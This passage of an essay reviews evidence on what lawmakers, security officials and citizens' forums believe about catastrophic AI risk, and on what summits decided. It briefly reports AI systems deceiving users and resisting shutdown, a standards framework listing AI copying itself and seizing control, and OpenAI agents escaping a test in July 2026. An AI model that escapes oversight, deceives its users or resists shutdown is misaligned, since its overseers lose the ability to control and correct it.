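Lawmakers rarely answer surveys, so there is much less evidence about their beliefs than about those of voters or AI researchers. Most of it comes from their public remarks, which are chosen for voters to hear, and from advocates, who meet only the politicians willing to see them. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI, and it covered uses such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of any national legislature how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

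### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls local officials, drew random samples both times. Different people answered each wave, so the results can't show whether any individual official changed their mind.

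| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |

Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in what officials thought AI would do to jobs, surveillance, democracy or the chance of war between great powers by 2050. The exception was a broader question about AI's overall effect up to 2100, where the share expecting a negative effect rose from 35 to 55 per cent. That rise is well beyond sampling error, although the question was also part of a separate experiment that may have influenced the answers.

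The published results include nothing on extinction or loss of control. The nearest topic is great-power war, which 56 per cent of respondents thought AI would make more likely. Of the specific policies listed, officials most often supported stricter data privacy rules, which 80 per cent favoured, so a preference for regulation may not reflect fear of catastrophe. Just over half said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. These answers are more than three years old and come from town and county officials, so they are weak evidence of what Congress knows in 2026.

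### Briefings in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez, covers the meetings up to mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the lawmakers were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for small tasks such as help with a speech. Very few were up to date on its risks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, so the office rarely has anyone free to study AI.

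These figures are one person's impressions, and they leave out the lawmakers who never replied to her emails. She first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI and later wrote to others without an introduction. If accepting a 45-minute briefing suggests interest, the rest of Parliament may know even less. But ControlAI has a reason to see lawmakers as uninformed, since its work is to inform them.

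Many used the meetings to ask what they called silly questions. Some suspected that technology executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. Others couldn't reconcile the warning with the AI they had tried, like the staff member who said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. The defeatists argued that deliberation couldn't keep up with AI. They pointed out that governments had failed to get videos of suicides off the internet, and asked how those governments could manage something as powerful as AI.

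García Martínez's second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 14 of them for staff alone. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to do so. ControlAI asked them to sign a public statement, and lack of knowledge was not the only obstacle. The first MPs and staff to see the text predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Early supporters took the greatest risk, because they could not point to colleagues who had already signed. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues and recruitment sped up. Others needed something practical to do, and one parliamentarian interrupted a briefing halfway through to object, "I can go home very aware and still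 not know what to do."

By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by members of a group that works with ControlAI. Ninety-three of them sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, which means that roughly 7 per cent of the 650 MPs had signed. Friedman (2025), in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, names a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne of Ladyton, among the supporters. By July the campaign had a prominent leader in Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, as reported by Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

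The signatures are weaker evidence of belief than they appear. On extinction, the statement only reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk a global priority. It does claim directly that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and it asks the government to keep a promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A lawmaker could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely, and signing does not commit anyone to the prohibition that ControlAI wants. Some supporters have gone further. The MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

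About one in three lawmakers in the first account agreed to sign. By May 2026 the rate was nearly one in two among those who had not backed the campaign before their meeting. The rate may have risen because the subject had become respectable, or because supporters were introducing colleagues who already leaned their way. In either case, many lawmakers took a public position after a single meeting on a subject they barely knew, so their earlier silence can hardly have been a considered rejection of the warning. They also signed without balanced deliberation, since they, like the audience at Harvard, had mainly heard one side.

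Ministers knew more. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Ten months later, his former department responded to the campaign by telling Friedman that existing rules already regulated AI in Britain. Companies have far better access to ministers than campaigners do. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted 37 meetings between the department's ministers and Google or its AI lab DeepMind, and 28 with all non-industry groups combined. The records don't show how often anyone raised the risk of catastrophe.

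### What national security professionals would tolerate

People who answer anonymously avoid some of the pressure of signing publicly. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, invited 350 people working on national security to take a confidential survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 111 completed it. Of these, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the United States government, for a median of ten years (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). They included retired generals and former under secretaries. About 16 had worked in or for Congress.

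The institute found the survey's respondents through professional contacts and paid each 150 dollars. Ninety-three per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they know the subject much better than a typical official. The Future of Life Institute, which runs the petition against superintelligence, supported the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who consider AI an important issue.

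The researchers asked respondents how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Twenty-six per cent put the probability at 10 per cent or more, while most chose lower figures. The researchers then asked what probability of such a catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35 per cent, would accept only a chance below 1 per cent, while 12 per cent would accept a chance of 20 per cent or higher. Nearly a quarter were too uncertain to name a limit.

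Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions. The numbers of people below follow from the published percentages.

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The institute combined the first two rows and announced that 61 per cent put the risk at or above the level they would accept. But respondents chose ranges, not exact figures. Someone who estimated the risk at 2 per cent and would tolerate 4 could have chosen the same range both times, even though her estimate was below her limit. Only the 25 people in the first row clearly thought the risk exceeded what society should accept. They are fewer than half of those who answered both questions and less than a quarter of the whole sample. The report nevertheless attributes the result to "a majority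 of respondents" in its foreword, and states elsewhere that most believe the risk already exceeds their threshold.

Even with the smaller number, the comparison is valuable because it separates awareness from consent, which ordinary polls on concern do not. Some well-informed people think their country is running a larger risk than it should. The 22 people in the last row are no less aware of the danger but would accept it, perhaps because they think the race for AI leadership is worth the risk.

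Respondents gave much higher figures for loss of control. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreported this as 33 per cent of respondents expecting it to happen. Yet a majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 per cent, so most evidently think humanity would survive a loss of control.

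When the respondents ranked threats to the United States, 72 per cent put deliberate misuse by adversaries, for instance with biological or cyber weapons, among their top three, and 39 per cent included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. AI researchers and the public also tend to worry more about what people will do with AI than about what it might do by itself.

Many respondents doubted that their own institutions understood the technology. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Respondents complained that senior officials lacked technical expertise and that the government couldn't test companies' claims itself. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, highlighted their fear of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Officials who depend on a developer to explain its product may hear only the developer's preferred account of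 the risk.

The survey closed just before news of the summer's break-ins spread. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, is sure they would have influenced the results.

### What members of Congress say

An independent analyst used language models to try to learn what members of the United States Congress think about AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on the subject. GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person across most mental tasks), how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. On the last scale, 0 meant a member didn't treat China as relevant to AI, and 100 meant China was the only reason for the member's position. The analyst compared these scores with a measure of how liberal or conservative each member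 was.

The search found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members, from both parties, appeared to take AGI seriously. Those most worried about existential risk were mainly Democrats, while the most conservative members were more likely to talk only about China.

About a third of the 20 who took AGI seriously worried mainly about losing a race, rather than about AGI itself. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said humankind might have been better off not discovering AI, but "the cat's out of the bag". By contrast, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies, argued that Congress couldn't ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity.

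The analyst checked many of the quotations and found few errors. The scores are rough, though, because the analyst only spot-checked them and a language model may grade the same statement differently on another day. A web search also finds more from members who speak often or attract press coverage. The choice of models suggests that the work was done before the summer of 2026, so it probably misses whatever members said after the break-ins.

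A larger problem is that members who say nothing in public may still know the arguments. They may find them unconvincing, leave the subject to colleagues on the relevant committee, or fear looking foolish. If only one in ten members who took the danger seriously said so in public, 20 speakers would mean 200 concerned members. The British campaign shows that lawmakers may wait for others to speak first. The national security survey suggests something similar among officials. Of the 42 people who completed its cybersecurity section, 93 per cent favoured mandatory regulation, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that this anonymous agreement has not led to broad public calls for regulation.

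There is also direct, though only anecdotal, evidence of ignorance. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who visited congressional offices between December 2024 and April 2025. One representative didn't know that people can't simply look inside a language model to see how it reaches its answers. The director of a district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre was. Advocates remember such meetings because they are striking, so these examples may not be typical.

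By the autumn of 2026, members of Congress had many more opportunities to hear the warning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe how, in August, the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI to brief them on the break-ins, and advocacy groups wrote to Congress to demand an investigation. In September, Sanders and Casar put forward their bill to ban superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, whose warnings Beyer had cited, gave Congress a closed-door briefing that autumn. In private, members can ask the basic questions that British parliamentarians were glad to ask ControlAI. But voters can't judge how their representatives weighed a warning if they don't know what was said. By Gutmann and Thompson's standard, representatives owe the public their reasons, and a private briefing can prepare them for public debate but can't replace it.

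### Canada, Europe and China

ControlAI has taken its briefings to other countries. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reports in *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. One employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and Canada's Parliament held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses Miotti names, including Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, are well known for warning of the danger. He doesn't name every witness, so the committees may also have heard from sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor. In December 2025, Miotti told Friedman that most lawmakers still had not heard about superintelligence and its dangers.

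In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read that year's statement on extinction aloud to the European Parliament. Every member who was listening heard it, but one sentence in a long speech is weak evidence of what they understood or believed. There appears to be no European counterpart to the American survey of security professionals.

Chinese officials are harder still to study, since few would answer a foreign pollster candidly about state policy. Official documents show that at least some of them are familiar with the idea that humans could lose control of AI. In September 2024, a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that listed the possibility of future systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and trying to seize control from humans. The document does not show how many senior leaders share the concern, or how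 they rank it against falling behind the United States. There is little evidence that they fear the danger enough to slow down.

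## Public forums on AI and the questions they were given

The lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed heard mainly one side, and most people who answer polls about AI have heard no experts. Organisers of mini-publics try to solve both problems by giving a randomly selected group time to question experts and debate one another. Governments, universities and AI companies have run forums on AI since 2023. Most of these forums covered how people should use or govern the technology, so their results are limited evidence of whether people consent to building it.

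### How a mini-public works

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) places citizens' assemblies at the larger end of mini-publics, with about 100 people deliberating for about 20 days. The method has a long record outside AI, and Fortune (2023) cited an OECD count of nearly 600 cases in two decades. EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, held a smaller assembly over two weekends in November 2025, and EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents its steps in unusual detail.

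The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, supplied by the national statistical office. Of the recipients, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of those volunteered to take part for four days. Forty-nine per cent of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44 per cent of all respondents, and fewer placed themselves on the political right. The organisers therefore drew 40 members in a lottery weighted to bring the group closer to the population. Of these members, 37.5 per cent had a university-level education. But only 2.5 per cent of the people invited had volunteered, and people willing to spend two weekends on AI may differ from their neighbours in ways that age and education don't reveal and weighting can't correct.

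On the first day, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained how AI works, and two members of the Swiss parliament discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. The participants agreed on rules for listening and sharing speaking time. The next day, they heard from more experts, then worked in small groups to list the issues that mattered to them, and sorted these into eight clusters. On the second weekend, they cut the clusters to five and wrote proposals. They settled disagreements by vote and edited the final text together on a large screen.

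The participants produced 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. None calls for a halt, although the participants chose the issues themselves and wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". In the earlier survey, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly came closest to addressing this concern in its preamble, which called for limiting how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves.

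Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so few can have felt pushed. But people can't easily notice the absence of an argument they have never heard. The main expert also worked for the organiser, and one proposal is to provide lasting funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. This doesn't prove that participants were steered, since 57 per cent of survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly.

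James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), organisers poll a random sample, give its members balanced briefing materials, and bring them together in small groups that can question competing experts. They then poll the participants again. The result is the change between the two polls, so the participants don't have to agree on a text.

### Forums without a company sponsor

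Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a national deliberative poll on AI in October 2025. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and a separate group of 52 from Colorado. They discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make or inform decisions about people in areas such as hiring, health care and housing. The law did not cover generative AI or superintelligence, so the poll had no question in which participants could say that nobody should build a superintelligent system. Rose notes that Colorado had repealed and replaced the law by June 2026.

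The British People's Panel on AI met in the week of the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its members, drawn from across England, questioned experts, attended fringe events and followed news from the summit, where ministers and company heads were meeting separately. Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* that their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens and the global south. They also wanted citizens to be central to Britain's own AI governance.

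Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI while it held the rotating presidency of the EU Council in 2024. The organisers sent 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people (Agence Europe, 2024). Over three weekends between February and April, the panel discussed the future of AI in Europe and agreed on nine key messages. The Belgian EU Presidency acknowledged in *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* that some distance remained between the citizens' concerns and the EU's AI Act. The panel could do little to close that gap because the European Parliament approved the Act in March, while the panel was still meeting.

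A county in Washington State gave its residents a more direct route to lawmakers. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that organisers sent 15,000 letters and that the county council agreed in advance to receive the recommendations. Twenty-nine residents, each paid 500 dollars, met over three weekends in 2026. They passed 35 recommendations, including one for a board to oversee the county's use of AI. Each recommendation needed 80 per cent support in an anonymous vote, and a proposal that AI should assist county employees but not replace whole departments failed with 79 per cent.

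According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the residents' assembly was meant to work out how the county government should use AI, "or if it should at all". The county was already using it to suggest questions for emergency-call operators and to read licence plates. One participant, Hillary Moralez, arrived hoping to "basically just stop everything" and came away believing that this was "completely not an option". Another, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators steered the group back to the subject whenever someone mentioned the environmental impact of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, whose nonprofit facilitated the assembly, replied that it had to concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own recommendations on the environmental impact, which the organisers agreed to print as an appendix.

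Her reply also explains why other forums avoided the larger question. Snohomish County can't stop OpenAI from training a model, and neither can Belgium or Switzerland. A local assembly that voted to ban superintelligence would have given its council a recommendation the council couldn't carry out. The excuse is weaker for national forums in the United States, where most of the leading companies are based.

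### What companies did with public input

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants voted online on one another's statements and could add their own. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared this model with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution remained a research model, but Anthropic later chose a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to add to the constitution for Claude, its commercial product. Frazier (2026) nevertheless finds in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution.

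In 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of 100,000 dollars each for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI". It asked for ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow within the law, and said that the results would not bind the company for the time being. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the funded projects. Members of the American public answered open questions about how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Software was used to find answers that people from different groups supported, GPT-4 drafted these into rules, and experts and the public revised the drafts. The process involved more than 1,500 participants, took two weeks and cost about 10,000 dollars. The resulting guidelines had 75 to 81 per cent support.

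Another grant team, Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), wrote that decisions about how AI "is developed and deployed carry enormous weight". OpenAI later set up a small team to gather public input. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries and changed parts of its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. As at Anthropic, the changes concerned the behavior of a model the company had already decided to build.

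Meta hired Stanford's lab to run its Community Forums. In the forum on generative AI, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated about how chatbots should develop and interact with humans, according to *Navigating the Future of AI* from Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab. The lab published the full findings in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, reports that it has since grown into a joint effort by several companies, but he doesn't name a product that the forums changed.

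The joint effort's first forum, in November 2025, had 503 participants in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the companies involved, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Participants considered how companies should build and deploy AI agents. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to medical or financial uses if, for instance, the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. User approval would not have prevented the break-ins of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, because there was no user to approve their actions.

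Lovely's charge that such exercises are market research is only partly fair. A company testing a product does not usually recruit random samples, let outside academics and campaigners check its briefing materials for balance, or have a university publish the results. Fishkin says the industry forum helps align AI with society's values and also builds trust. Because the findings are published, critics can also cite them if a company ignores them.

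The defence and the accusation describe the use of the results in much the same way, though. Rose argues that public input will "ease anxiety, and boost adoption", and calls public concern a commercial risk for companies. In all these exercises the company chose the subject and could disregard the answer. A company could partly meet the objection by promising beforehand to explain publicly why it rejected any recommendation. It would also have to let participants say that they didn't want the product, which a firm doing market research would normally want to know.

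### Who could answer "do not build this"

The table applies the four tests of deliberation to the forums and to an inquiry by Project Save the World, a Canadian peace group. According to Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), members of the group discussed AI weekly for five weeks in late 2025. The organisers could not select participants by lot, so the members registered for the inquiry and promised to study at home.

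| Forum | Who took part | How they were informed | Could they answer "do not build this"? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel, England, 2023 | Panel from across England | A week with experts and summit events | Unclear; the brief was broad, and the leading proposals concern governance | No |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 people by lot | Three weekends | Unclear; the subject was the future of AI in Europe | No |
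| Stanford national poll, 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 from Colorado | Briefing and discussion | No; the subject was a law on predictive algorithms | No |
| EPFL assembly, 2025 | 40 people by weighted lot | Four days with experts and politicians | They could have proposed it, but nobody put the question and no proposal asks for it | No |
| Snohomish assembly, 2026 | 29 people by lot | Three weekends with experts | No; at most they could oppose the county's own use of AI | No, but the council agreed to consider the results |
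| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Mainly one another's statements | No; they chose principles for a model | No |
| OpenAI grant project, 2023 | More than 1,500 Americans | Online dialogue, with expert review | No; they wrote rules for assistants | No |
| Meta forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Deliberative poll | No; the subject was how chatbots should develop and behave | No |
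| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Deliberative poll | No; the subject was how to build and deploy agents | No |
| Project Save the World, 2025 | Registered members, no lot | Five weeks of study and discussion | Unclear; it was an inquiry into AI risk | No |

None of these forums is known to have directly asked people chosen by lot whether anyone should build superintelligence. Participants in Switzerland, and perhaps in England and Belgium, could have raised the question themselves. But people with only a few days to cover all of AI are unlikely to reach a question that nobody has prepared them to discuss, so their silence is poor evidence that they would accept superintelligence.

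Organisers can offer a real choice to stop, as South Korea did in 2017 when a deliberative poll asked whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes how organisers surveyed the panel before it received information, again after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session. A majority chose to resume, and the government did. A citizen board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had considered a similar choice about genetic engineering in 1976. A government can therefore include a halt among the options without asking for a ban, and a vote to continue would give AI companies a much better claim to public consent than they have now.

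The Korean case was simpler in one way, because the reactors were in Korea and the government could stop them. An American assembly on superintelligence could address only American companies, and its members would have to consider what China might do. Organizers could ask them a conditional question, such as whether the United States should stop if China agreed to stop too.

### Whether information changes views

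The Harvard book talk of March 2026 is the only event in this section that measured how an hour of argument about extinction changed people's estimates. Among the 89 matched participants, the median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change. Respondents chose from seven wide bands, which Kestin and Soares represented by their midpoints, so the median jumped 20 points when the middle answer moved up one band. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

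The audience was self-selected, and its mean estimate before the talk was about three times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Although the surveys were anonymous, some people may also have felt pressure to agree when asked the same questions again right after the talk. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who weren't convinced were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the matched sample overstates the change.

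Confidence rose along with the estimates. The share who felt very or completely confident increased from 17 to 28 per cent, with the largest gain among newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were revising their beliefs and not merely becoming confused. That is plausible, but newcomers may also have been overconfident. Few people could judge in an hour how much weight to give, for example, Kestin's counterargument that language models trained on human writing might understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI.

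Harvard also had no control group. Stanford's national poll did, with 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado to compare with those who deliberated. If a news story changed everyone's opinions during the poll, it should have changed the control group's too, so the lab could subtract that effect. But the groups are small. If opinion on a question is evenly split, the margin of error on the difference between the deliberators and the control group is about 9 points nationally and about 18 in Colorado. Comparing the same people before and after would narrow those margins, but modest shifts in Colorado would still be hard to detect.

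Participants in an earlier controlled deliberative poll considered whether public authorities should use AI to help allocate refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. After learning about the three cases, they did become more supportive overall of using AI in such decisions, Stanford CDDRL reports. Participants in the Swiss assembly also viewed AI more favourably by the end, and the change was statistically significant. In *Let's give people power over AI* (Tennison and Davies), the organisers of the People's Panel describe its members as more hopeful about AI's uses once they understood it better.

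Information thus made the Harvard audience more afraid of AI and the members of other forums more favourable towards it. The Harvard audience learned how AI might kill everyone, while the others learned mostly about practical uses. The results are compatible, because someone can be pleased that AI translates for patients and still want nobody to build superintelligence. Neither result predicts how a random sample would vote on building superintelligence after hearing Soares and a well-prepared critic for equal time.

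Discussion can also bring opponents closer. According to *DeliberationBench*, deliberative polls have reduced polarisation on complicated policy questions, but less so on issues that are mainly about political identity. In Snohomish County, Moralez came to appreciate AI for translation, while Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who used AI every day, began to think more about its social effects. Americans have recently divided along party lines over the risk of extinction from AI. If the issue becomes a matter of party identity, an assembly will find it harder to agree.

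### Proposals for assemblies on advanced AI

Sam Altman once described a "dream scenario" in which all humans would deliberate about how to govern AI. Several groups have since designed more practical alternatives. In mid-2024 Connected by Data, which ran the British panel, held interviews and workshops on a global citizens' assembly and set out five possible models for one. In one model, citizens would review AI summits and the scientific reports prepared for those summits. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes linking local deliberation to global meetings, and warns of a public backlash if people have no part in decisions. Landemore and Tang propose a more ambitious worldwide assembly that would act as a witness between rival powers.

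Others want permanent bodies. Ninety-nine people from government, the health service, finance, universities and the wider public met in Edinburgh for a day in 2026 and called for a standing British citizens' assembly on AI, according to University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report*. The participants were stakeholders, not a sample drawn by lot. Members of the Project Save the World inquiry also recommended an assembly, with members chosen by lot from the whole of humanity. They would serve for at most two or three years and work several hours a week, according to Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026).

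Frazier's proposal would give citizens the most legal power. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would take a three-month course on AI and then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions for AI models from entries by companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A federal agency would assess how models trained on each constitution performed. Companies could ignore the council, but only models that followed one of its chosen constitutions would qualify for federal contracts.

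This would give a company consultation consequences, because few developers would want to lose the government as a customer. But experts from government and industry would prepare the council's training, so critics of the industry might struggle to be heard. Frazier would also have members choose three constitutions to control how an AI system behaved, but leave the decision to build it with the company.

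Even supporters of assemblies think citizens should not decide everything. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that ordinary people are well placed to say what their society values and how much risk it should accept. They could also judge afterwards whether a company or government had acted properly. Xiyue would not have them diagnose a technical failure, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. They also should not run the response to an emergency, though they could set limits in advance on what officials may do.

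Before the summer's break-ins, for example, an assembly could have decided when a company must stop training, and afterwards it could have examined whether OpenAI had done enough before resuming. It could not have traced OpenAI's agents through the company's network, and nobody should have waited for an assembly before shutting the agents down. By Xiyue's reasoning, whether to build superintelligence is also a proper question for citizens, because it depends on how much risk to accept. Organisers would have to present experts' disagreement about the size of that risk fairly, because summarising it as a single number would largely settle the outcome.

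Speed is a more serious difficulty. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a proposal for juries to oversee highly capable AI, claims that the juries can reconvene fast enough to keep up with technological change. Konya and colleagues needed only two weeks, but their participants wrote rules on narrow subjects and did not meet. Replacing people with software would be faster, and researchers have tested this using the Shin-Kori poll. For each language model they tried, they created 498 simulated citizens from the real participants' first survey answers. The simulated citizens did not reproduce the panel's starting opinions or how those opinions changed, and letting them debate did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each reason alone.

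Even a well-run assembly cannot by itself meet Dahl's standard of an equal vote at the decisive stage, because only the few people drawn by lot can vote in it. Ireland addressed this by having its assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion make recommendations, which the whole electorate then voted on in referendums. A country could do the same for superintelligence, with an assembly hearing the evidence and writing a fair question for the electorate to vote on. This would also address Sidley's problem of what to put on the ballot.

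## What elections, laws and summits have decided

Hardly any of the citizens' forums on AI let participants answer "do not build this", and governments and voters hardly ever had a halt to development among their options either until September 2026, when two members of Congress proposed one in a bill. Defenders of ordinary politics would say the forums didn't need to offer that answer, because elected governments can give it themselves. Governments have had many occasions to do so since 2023, at four international summits and in legislatures from Brussels to Sacramento, and American voters elected a new Congress in November 2026. Catastrophic risk came up on many of these occasions.

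### Four summits and a dialogue

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. One roundtable dealt specifically with loss of control over AI. The guest list was short, and more than 100 unions, campaign groups and experts complained in an open letter that the meeting had shut out the people AI would affect most.

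| Meeting | Who took part | Was catastrophic risk on the agenda? | Was stopping an option? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, the EU, companies, some researchers and campaigners | Yes, as the main subject | The declaration proposes no halt | Joint declaration, plans for government testing, an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments and 16 companies | Yes | Only if a company decided to stop itself | Voluntary company commitments |
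| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people from about 100 countries | Only marginally | No | A statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Governments, companies and researchers from around the world | Only marginally | No | A non-binding declaration |
| US–China talks, September 2026 | Two governments | Yes, to judge by the American name for the talks | No agreement to pause | A channel for reporting incidents, and further talks |

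The Seoul summit came closest to a decision about stopping AI development. The companies that signed its Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, promised to define in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. But each company set its own limit, and no government could enforce the promises.

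Before the Paris summit, the organisers consulted more than 10,000 people online, but they had widened the subject to include jobs, culture and energy use. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The Delhi summit prioritised economic development and access to AI, and the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI outright. The governments at Delhi represented far more of the world's population than those at Bletchley, but much less of the programme covered the danger that had prompted that first summit.

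Senator Sanders wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty pausing advanced AI development when they met in September 2026, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The two governments instead agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Washington called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing's statement called them the China–U.S. AI Dialogue.

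The agreement is weak evidence against the race argument, since talking does not require either side to slow down. An incident channel could still prevent a disaster, because a government whose rival tells it about an escaped system is less likely to mistake the system's actions for an attack. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi also agreed on one substantive limit, affirming that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

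### From closed forums to binding rules

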